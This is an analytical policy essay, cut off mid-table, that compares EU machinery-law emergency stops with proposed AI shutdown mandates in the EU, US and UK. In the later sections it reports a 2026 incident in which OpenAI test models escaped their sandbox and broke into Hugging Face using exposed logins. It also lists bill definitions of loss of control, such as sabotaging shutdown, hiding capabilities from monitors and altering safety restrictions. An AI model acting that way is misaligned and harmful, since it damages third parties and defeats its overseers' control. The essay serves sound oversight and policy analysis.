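# Emergency stop rules in machinery law as a model for AI stop mandates

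## What EU machinery law requires of an emergency stop

An emergency stop is a function that a person starts with one action to halt a hazardous process and avert existing or imminent danger. Its familiar form is the red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background found on lathes, conveyor belts and industrial robots. European law has required emergency stops on most machines since the early 1990s, under a 1989 directive.

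Lawmakers now propose a similar requirement for artificial intelligence. An AI stop mandate here means a legal duty to maintain people's ability to interrupt, suspend or shut down an AI system. Machinery law is an obvious place to look for a precedent. Manufacturers and inspectors have worked with its stop clause for more than thirty years, and it covers questions that any AI mandate will also face: who must provide the stop, how fast it must work, what happens after someone uses it, and when a product may do without one.

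### From the 1989 Directive to the 2023 Regulation

The Council of the European Communities adopted the first Machinery Directive, *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), to remove barriers to trade in machines and to reduce the social cost of the many accidents they caused. Member states had very different rules on accident prevention, which obstructed trade without necessarily making workers safer in one country than in another. The Directive replaced these rules with one set of health and safety requirements, and a manufacturer whose machine met them could sell it in every member state. Member states had to apply the new rules from 31 December 1992. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which led to a later recast, the rules applied in full from 1 January 1995.

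The 1989 text left out mobile machinery and lifting equipment. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 June 1991 amending Directive 89/392/EEC* (1991) added requirements for the risks of both and corrected what the Council called "certain imperfections" in the general requirements. Directive 98/37/EC, the European Union's *The approximation of the laws of the Member States relating to machinery* (1998), tidied up the text after further amendments. It lasted until 28 December 2009, and the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) replaced it the next day. According to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), that revision clarified and consolidated the rules without radical changes.

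The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike a directive, which each member state must implement through its own law, a regulation applies directly throughout the Union.

The emergency stop clause has barely changed through all of this. Its purpose, its two exceptions and its requirements for speed and visibility are almost the same in the 2023 text as they were in 1989. Two sentences were added later, one on keeping the stop available in every operating mode and one on its role as a backup. The wording has probably lasted because the drafters described a result without naming a technology.

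### Goals in law, detail in standards

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements ("essential requirements" for short), which are binding goals for design and construction. The technical detail is in harmonised standards, which are European standards that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but a machine that conforms to them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The clause on emergency stops, for example, doesn't mention a button, colour or circuit, and the red button on a yellow background comes from a standard.

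The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment to determine which requirements apply. The manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine, including its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is wrong use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and judges whether the risk needs reducing. If it does, Annex III requires the manufacturer first to eliminate the hazard through design or, failing that, to minimise the risk through design, then to take protective measures against any remaining risk, and finally to warn users about what is left and tell them what training or protective equipment they need.

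The requirements are binding, but two general principles limit them. A requirement applies only where the machine presents the corresponding hazard. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to reach one of the goals, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

Before selling the machine, the manufacturer compiles technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. On most machines, the CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and no official has looked at it beforehand. Annex I of the Regulation lists categories with stricter procedures, some of which involve a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have authorised to assess products before sale. The authorities oversee all other machines mostly after sale. Manufacturers must keep the documentation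 for at least ten years, hand it over when an authority makes a reasoned request, and correct, withdraw or recall machines that turn out not to comply.

### Normal, operational and emergency stops

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III describes three ways of stopping a machine. For the normal stop (1.2.4.1), every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete halt, and every workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. The stop control takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the energy supply must be cut off to the actuators concerned, which are the parts that turn energy into motion, such as motors or hydraulic cylinders.

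Some machines need power while stopped. A robot arm, for example, may have to hold its position while a worker loads the next part. Section 1.2.4.2 therefore allows an operational stop, which leaves the actuators energised. Because a machine in that state could in principle move again at any moment, its control system must monitor and maintain the standstill. The 1989 Directive did not include this category of stop.

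The emergency stop (1.2.4.3) differs from other stop controls in its purpose, which is to stop the hazardous process. The clause does not specify whether the power must be cut. It leaves the means to the designer and to the standards, which categorize stops by whether and when they cut the power. Other parts of Annex III give the emergency stop priority over the rest of the controls. The selected operating mode overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop. On a machine with several control positions, using one position locks out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops.

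### The emergency stop clause, part by part

**Purpose.** A machine must have at least one emergency stop device to "enable actual or impending danger to be averted". Because the danger need only be impending, a person can press the device before anyone is injured. The device only enables that person to act, and it does nothing until they do. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014), which the Commission's machinery working group approved as a reading of the 2006 Directive, distinguishes emergency stops from protective devices such as pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners, which also interrupt a machine's movement. The emergency stop supplements these devices. Protective devices and guards, such as fences, together make up the safeguards, which protect people without anyone having to act.

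The duty has two exceptions, both dating from 1989. The first applies when an emergency stop would not make a machine safer, either because it would not stop the machine any sooner or because it would not make possible the special measures that the danger requires. For example, an emergency stop adds little if the ordinary stop control already halts the machine as fast as physically possible. Whether this exception applies has to be judged for each machine. The second exempts all portable machinery that the operator holds or guides by hand, such as power drills.

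**Controls that people can find and reach.** Emergency stop controls must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible, because a split-second reaction may be crucial. On construction machinery, manufacturers sometimes surround the button with a protective collar to prevent accidental presses and keep debris from jamming it. According to the European Commission's paper, a full collar is unacceptable in principle, though a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one is suitable. The switch that disconnects the machine's power supply can also serve as the emergency stop if the operator can readily reach it and it meets certain electrical standards, but the paper describes this as an exception and recommends the normal device wherever possible. Annex III also allows an emergency stop to be inside the danger zone where necessary, although most other controls must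 be outside it.

The emergency stop device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The clause sets no time limit in seconds, and its two requirements can conflict. If a gripper holds a heavy load by electrical power alone, cutting the power is the quickest way to stop it but drops the load on anyone underneath. Another provision of Annex III also forbids control systems from letting anything the machine is holding fall. The fastest stop the law permits may therefore be slower than the fastest one available. Where necessary, the device must also trigger certain protective movements, or allow someone to trigger them, such as moving rollers apart to free a trapped hand.

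Letting go of the button does not cancel an emergency stop. The device stays engaged and sustains the stop command until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one. The Council's 1989 Directive did not allow the control to trigger the stop before reaching its engaged position, which prevented a stop that failed to latch. The 2023 text forbids a device that can engage without triggering a stop command. This prevents the opposite fault, which is worse for someone with a hand in the machine because the button looks pressed while the machine keeps running.

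An emergency stop must be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". This matters most during setting-up, cleaning and repair, when workers may have removed a guard or disabled a protective device. A European Commission paper applied the rule to the flap stop, a device common on small bench drills from outside the EU. A yellow flap with a red mushroom button on it covers the machine's ordinary start and stop contacts, and hitting the button presses the flap onto the stop contact. If a user leaves the flap open, however, there is nothing to hit. The paper concluded that a flap stop cannot serve as an emergency stop, however well it works when closed.

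Emergency stop devices must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer cannot leave out a fence because the machine has a stop button. The rule fits the prescribed order of risk reduction, in which the stop comes after a hazard analysis, a safer design and a set of safeguards. It also makes practical sense, because a button helps only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the control and presses it in time. A mandate in another field that copies only the emergency stop would therefore adopt the measure that machinery law relies on least.

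Section 1.2.4.4 extends the duty to machines that work together. Their stop controls, including emergency stops, must be able to halt all related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. Stopping a press is of little use if the conveyor behind it keeps feeding in metal sheets. The 1989 version referred to equipment "upstream and/or downstream", which suggests a production line. The present wording leaves out position and covers any related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running.

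There is no official guidance yet on these sections of the new Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a compliance software company, reported in November 2026 that the Commission had released four chapters of its new guide. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. Until a chapter on stopping appears, readers have to rely on the older guidance, which is not binding but explains nearly identical wording.

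### Why a software model is not a machine

The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort, joined together for a specific application. The definition has included a moving part since 1989. A language model has no moving parts. It consists of weights, the stored numbers that training produces, which a computer uses to generate outputs. The computer has moving parts in its cooling fans, but Article 2 excludes information technology equipment to the extent that it comes under the directives on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment.

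The Regulation's definitions mention software only in relation to a machine. An assembly that lacks only its software already counts as machinery. Software by itself does not, and the Regulation covers it only as a safety component, a term that now includes digital components and software. To qualify, the program must perform a safety function for a product under the Regulation, its maker must sell it separately, and its failure must endanger people. A vision model that detects workers near a robot could meet that test, but a chatbot or a coding agent would not.

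AI built into a physical machine is not always covered by the Regulation, which also excludes cars, most means of transport by air, water and rail, weapons, machinery designed specially for the military or police, and machinery built specially for temporary use in research laboratories. The stopping rules for self-driving cars come from outside the Regulation.

Machinery law therefore does not apply to most of the systems that AI stop mandates target, though it offers an analogy for them. If a machine covered by the Regulation contains AI, it needs an emergency stop like any other, and its manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the foreseeable ways its behaviour may change as it learns.

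The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, settled an overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act's duties will not apply directly to high-risk AI that is itself a machine or serves as a safety component in one. The Commission must write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the emergency stop clause, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, interprets the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

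## What AI stop mandates ask for

An AI stop mandate can impose a duty on companies to build a way to halt their systems, give a public authority the power to order a halt whether or not the system's owner agrees, or do both. Machinery law contains mainly the duty to build. The manufacturer fits the emergency stop, and whoever is near the machine decides when to press it. Authorities can have a non-compliant machine withdrawn from the market, but they have no button to stop a machine while it is running.

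### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider, the company that develops or markets the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its limits and override its output, among other things. Article 14(4)(e) adds that they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". A safe state is one in which the system causes no harm even if nobody does anything further, but the Act does not define the term or set a time limit for reaching that state.

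Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for. High-risk uses include biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. A model is not high-risk just because it is powerful, so Article 14 does not require a stop for a general chatbot or coding agent unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, with machinery following a separate route. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system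 that reaches the market in November 2027 without a stop could therefore stay on sale without one.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is a bill before the U.S. Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

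Unlike the AI Act, which bases its duty on how a system is used, the bill before the U.S. Congress bases its duty on size. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The duty falls on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' earnings. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The duty would probably also not apply to a company that only publishes its model weights for download, because it hosts nothing, or to a laboratory that uses a model only internally.

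Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring each of these companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

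The bill says the Secretary must consider, but need not impose, a requirement for graduated measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. These include slowing inference, reducing computing power, disabling a capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's office goes further than the text and presents the bill as also requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems.

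Under the bill, if the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. It can go to a federal appeals court or ask the Secretary to reconsider, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The bill enforces these duties through audits and daily fines.

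Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

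Only the second requires any harm. The definition of loss of control is especially broad, since AI systems also pursue unintended goals in small ways. But the bill is narrower than machinery law in its timing. A machine's emergency stop is meant to avert actual or impending danger, whereas the Secretary could give an order only after an incident had happened.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses, and without the exclusion a successful safety test could count as an emergency. However, the exclusion may rule out one of the two events that *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites as reasons for the bill, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its testing sandbox and hacked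 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the point is open. The other event concerned two Anthropic models with advanced hacking capabilities. A dangerous capability is not in itself a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown on that ground alone.

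### The UK's "last-resort powers"

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and the amendment's supporters included Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

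The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a relevant computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would not trigger the power unless a network had also been compromised.

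To support this power, the amendment would require data centre operators to install the infrastructure needed to carry out a shutdown, maintain secure channels for receiving the minister's direction, and hold regular emergency exercises. Operators would also have to complete an incident review before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction.

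The House of Commons debated the amendment, along with many others, on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By early September, members of the House of Lords were also calling for a kill switch. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). Parliament could still adopt such a power against the government's wishes, but that is unlikely.

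Government amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister direct organisations that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to disable it, where it could threaten national security, wherever in the world the supplier is. A hospital or power company could therefore have to disconnect an AI model that kept running for everyone else. The minister would have power over the customer rather than the supplier, and using it would be slow, because the minister would normally have to consult them both first and allow a reasonable time to comply.

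In October the government added a clause on AI security incidents. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December.

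### Stop duties and orders already in force

When Lieu introduced the US bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

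A comparable duty exists in finance. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately as an emergency measure. The rules call this "kill functionality", though the program that sent the orders can keep running.

The US government has also ordered a stop without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes the result as a de facto global shutdown, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. A stop order can be only as precise as the controls the company has already built, which is a good reason to combine the power to order a stop with a duty to build those controls.

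### Arguments for and against

The sponsors' main argument is that AI now takes actions, such as making financial transactions, as well as answering questions, but developers are not required to be able to intervene. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence of public demand, but not of whether the capability would work. The incidents are stronger evidence for the bill. According to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services. A week earlier, Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) had dismissed the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. The Hugging Face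 break-in makes that criticism hard to maintain about escapes, although the larger catastrophes that the bill's supporters fear remain hypothetical.

A more serious objection is that people will be too slow. The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Campaigners reply that much of the delay is avoidable. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* says that a developer who notices a problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI therefore wants governments to have the infrastructure in place beforehand. The secure channels and exercises in Sobel's amendment would serve that purpose. This answers the objection for an incident like OpenAI's,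 where four days left plenty of time to intervene once somebody had noticed, but not for an attack that is over in minutes.

Companies may also do only the minimum that a mandate requires. The US bill specifies no response time and requires no drills, and the shutdown standards that the government would publish under it are voluntary. Unless the Secretary's rule were stricter, a company might comply with an untested procedure. Some businesses already go further without a mandate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers from those who cannot. He may be right about customers worried about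 their own losses, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers. Machinery law deals with minimal compliance partly by making the emergency stop a backup that cannot replace other protection. Neither the US bill nor the UK amendment contains an equivalent rule.

Other critics worry about who would hold the power. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who may trigger a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it is justified. The US government has already given grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech (TechRound, *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*). The bill's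 sponsors reply that the government already shuts systems down, as it did in June, and that their bill would provide a clear authority and process. The bill does add a defined trigger and a route to court, but it leaves export controls in place, and it defines loss of control so loosely that a Secretary could easily use it as a pretext.

The British government argued instead that one country cannot stop dangerous AI alone. It told the BBC that people in other countries could still build or misuse a dangerous model that Britain had blocked (quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Ministers also fear that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as business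 secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

ControlAI answers that countries could build an international kill switch as well as national ones. No international switch exists, so for now the objection applies to Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models. It applies only in part, since a domestic switch could still protect British hospitals and power stations from a system running in a British data centre. The objection is much weaker for the United States, whose order in June took two models offline worldwide, although the US government cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

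## Deciding whether a stop would reduce the risk

Proposals for AI stops take for granted that stopping a system makes people safer. Machine manufacturers have to check this for each machine.

### The order of protective measures

A pair of powered rollers that draws sheet material into a machine could also draw in a worker's hand. For such risks, Section 1.1.2(b) of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation puts design first, protective measures second and warnings last. The manufacturer could first make the machine feed the material automatically, so that nobody reaches towards the rollers, then add a guard with a slot that admits the sheet but not a hand, and use warnings only for any remaining risk.

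ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing machine risks, follows the same order. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition identical to the 2010 text, lists automated feeding among the design measures. A manufacturer also cannot go straight to warnings. According to IBF Solutions, the instructions may not present a hazard as unavoidable if an affordable design change would remove it.

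The order puts first the measures that depend least on people's cooperation. An older edition of the standard, ISO (2003), explained that protection built into the machine tends to last, while safeguards break or workers bypass them, and users ignore instructions.

ISO 12100 deals with the emergency stop alongside safeguards, but classes it as a "complementary protective measure", together with ways of freeing trapped people and isolating a machine from its power supply. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, defines these measures as ones that designers use in conjunction with safe design, safeguarding or information for users. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard known as ISO 13850, rules out fitting an emergency stop button in place of a guard, in nearly the same words as Annex III. IBF Solutions' summary of the ISO 12100 step,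 "safeguarding and/or complementary protective measures", could suggest that a manufacturer may make that substitution.

The emergency stop is only a backup because a person has to activate it every time. Annex III also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and a roller machine that relied mainly on its stop button would need someone to watch the rollers all shift. An AI system has the same weakness if its main protection is a person watching its output, ready to interrupt. That person will probably get worse at the job the more rarely anything goes wrong.

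### When a machine needs no emergency stop

Some older mechanical presses could fall under the exception for machines that an emergency stop would not make safer. Their clutch stays engaged until the crankshaft has made a full turn, so the operator cannot halt a stroke once it has started. An emergency stop could prevent only the next stroke, and the ordinary stop control may do that just as well. Even under the exception, the manufacturer would have to keep hands out of the press by other means.

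The exception is narrower than it looks, because ISO 12100 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A stop that comes too late to prevent an injury still reduces the risk if it makes the injury less severe. Under ISO's draft revision, the designer should question whether an emergency stop is the best solution if the machine cannot stop quickly without creating new hazards, or if stopping would not reduce the risk.

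### A time budget for the rollers

Suppose the rollers run at 0.5 metres per second and catch a worker's glove. Someone needs 0.7 seconds to notice and 0.5 seconds to reach the button, and the rollers take another 0.3 seconds to run down:

0.5 m/s × (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) s = 0.75 m

At 0.5 m/s, the rollers would pull a trapped worker in by about 0.75 m during the 1.5 seconds before they stop, which is roughly the length of an adult's arm. This is slightly too high because the rollers slow down during the last 0.3 seconds, but assuming steady braking reduces it only to about 0.68 m. The human response takes 1.2 of the 1.5 seconds, so even brakes that worked instantly would leave 0.6 m. The 1.5-second estimate is also optimistic, because the trapped worker may be unable to reach the button and a colleague may be looking the other way.

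The rollers still need an emergency stop. Without one, they might keep pulling on the arm for much longer, and the stop can also separate the rollers to free it. But the calculation shows why the emergency stop cannot be the main protection.

A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one of them. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gave the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger in its 2010 edition as:

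S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the machine stops, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. If the curtain and its circuit react in 0.05 seconds, T is 0.35 seconds. The standard sets K at 1.6 m/s for distances above 0.5 m, and C is zero for a curtain fine enough to detect a finger. S is therefore 0.56 m. A coarser curtain that detects objects of 30 mm or more needs an allowance of 0.128 m, which brings S to about 0.69 m.

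At that distance, the rollers have stopped by the time the hand arrives. They take just as long to run down, but the stop begins before contact and nobody has to decide to trigger it. Running the rollers more slowly would also help, without anyone having to press anything.

Annex III contains a similar comparison for guards that open. If a worker could reach the danger zone before the risk has ceased, the guard must stay locked until the danger has passed, and a switch that stops the machine when the guard opens is not enough.

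Light curtains do not suit jobs where a worker feeds sheets by hand, because the worker would interrupt the beams with every sheet. For such jobs, Annex III requires guards over the parts of the rollers that the work does not use, and adjustable guards that restrict access to the rest.

### The same budget for an AI system

For an AI system, the time needed to stop has four parts: noticing the harm, deciding to stop the system, transmitting the order, and halting. Multiplying the total time by the rate at which the system does harm gives the harm done before it halts. The roller calculation has no separate part for deciding. ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to consider the effects of pressing the button before pressing it, which makes noticing and deciding almost a single act.

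The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during a test, allows a rough estimate of these entries. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date Hugging Face cut off access.

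| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI about earlier activity in the same type of test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 11 July | The compromise of Hugging Face's systems begins |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access the same day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
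| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over almost 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed, so the count overstates the damage. At that rate, about 27 actions would have taken place during a ten-minute response. Activity came in bursts, so the actual number could have been higher or lower, but the right person could still have limited this incident if they had known about it.

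Noticing the problem took the longest. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion eleven days after the first recovered action and seven days after the last. A person endangered by a machine is often close to its stop button. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but the models were under the control of OpenAI, which did not know what they had done. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that it still did not know which model the attacker had used. It therefore could not tell whom to ask for a stop. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

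Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by shutting the models out of its own systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already done this when the two security teams made contact. The intrusion had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

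Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as requiring developers to be able to shut down a model immediately, which would shorten the last entry in the budget. Even an instantaneous switch would have come a week too late for Hugging Face if OpenAI had used it on 20 July, when it recognised its models. The bill's incident reporting duty could help with noticing incidents, but a developer can report only those it has noticed itself. A duty to make AI agents traceable, so that a victim knows whom to call, would have helped more in this case.

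The decision about whether to stop also went wrong. On-call staff received an alert on 27 June and judged that the test could continue. Stopping it then might not have prevented the later intrusion, because OpenAI did interrupt its cyber tests after another alert on 5 July but resumed them two days later, and the models reached the internet again the next day. But OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff will hesitate if a stop is disruptive and they have to justify it. A pause that affects one test and loses no work is closer to the emergency stop button in ISO 13850, because the person ordering it has little to weigh up. An order under the US bill to shut down a commercial model is at the other extreme, because it requires consultation and a judgement about whether the shutdown is proportionate.

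The closest equivalent of a light curtain would be an automatic monitor that suspends an AI agent as soon as it tries to cross a set boundary, such as connecting to an outside network. The agent must not be able to do serious harm between crossing the boundary and being halted. At one action every 22 seconds, a monitor that reacted within a second would usually halt the agent before its next action. Detection is the harder part, because a monitor often has to distinguish a harmful action from an ordinary one, whereas a light curtain only has to register an interrupted beam. The monitor will work best where the boundary is simple enough that any crossing justifies a halt.

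### Which AI harms a stop can limit

A stop prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. It is most useful when the harm is ongoing, detectable while it happens, and reversible afterwards. For example, if an employer checks its hiring system's decisions and finds that it wrongly rejects qualified applicants, stopping the system protects later applicants, and the employer can reconsider the earlier ones. If the harm is irreversible, a stop can still limit it, but any harm done during the time budgeted for stopping is permanent.

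Some harm is done before anyone can react. The models in the July incident downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and stopping the models does not erase the copies. Hugging Face also had to revoke and replace the stolen credentials, because anyone who held them could still have used them.

A stop also doesn't help against harm that nobody notices. If a coding agent leaves a security flaw in a program and nobody finds it for a year, the stop control may have worked perfectly. That risk would be reduced by testing the code better rather than by making the stop faster.

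Stopping can also cause harm. Halting an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases may leave both incomplete, much as cutting power to a gripper makes it drop its load. The system may therefore need to finish or reverse a step before it halts.

A legislator could copy the machinery exception and exempt AI systems for which a stop would not reduce the risk. A developer that publishes its model weights would have a strong claim to the exemption, because halting its own servers would leave everyone else's copies running. In machinery law, an exempt manufacturer can omit the emergency stop but must still reduce the risk through design and safeguards, and has no backup if they fail. If an AI mandate covered only stops, an exempt developer would have no other duties under it, so developers of the systems that are hardest to stop would have the fewest duties.

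## Turning the duty into a design through technical standards

Once a manufacturer has decided that an emergency stop would reduce the risk, the law has only a few lines on what to build, so two competent engineers could read them and build quite different things. But nearly all manufacturers fit the same red button, mostly because of technical standards.

### The standards behind the button

Machinery standards have three levels. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, contain general principles. Type-B standards, such as ISO 13850 on emergency stops, deal with one safety aspect or one kind of protective device across many machines. Type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine, such as mechanical presses, and take precedence where they differ from the others.

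*EN 418:1992* (1992), from CEN, a European standards body, was the first standard to support the Directive's emergency stop clause. The British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop equipment, functional aspects. Principles for design* (1992), appeared on 15 December 1992, sixteen days before member states had to start applying the Directive. EN 418 already had a clause on the shape, colour and arrangement of the controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the first edition of ISO 13850 in 1996, and the second edition replaced EN 418 in Europe in 2006.

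The second edition made manual reset and a mechanical latch compulsory. The third and current edition, ISO (2015), added rules on how much of a plant each device stops and on shrouds that prevent accidental presses. It passed a review in December 2020, and ISO began another on 15 October 2025.

ISO 13850 applies to machines powered by any form of energy. Electrical machines also need the two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards below, and another ISO standard covers reliability.

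| Standard | Subject | Examples of what it settles |
|---|---|---|
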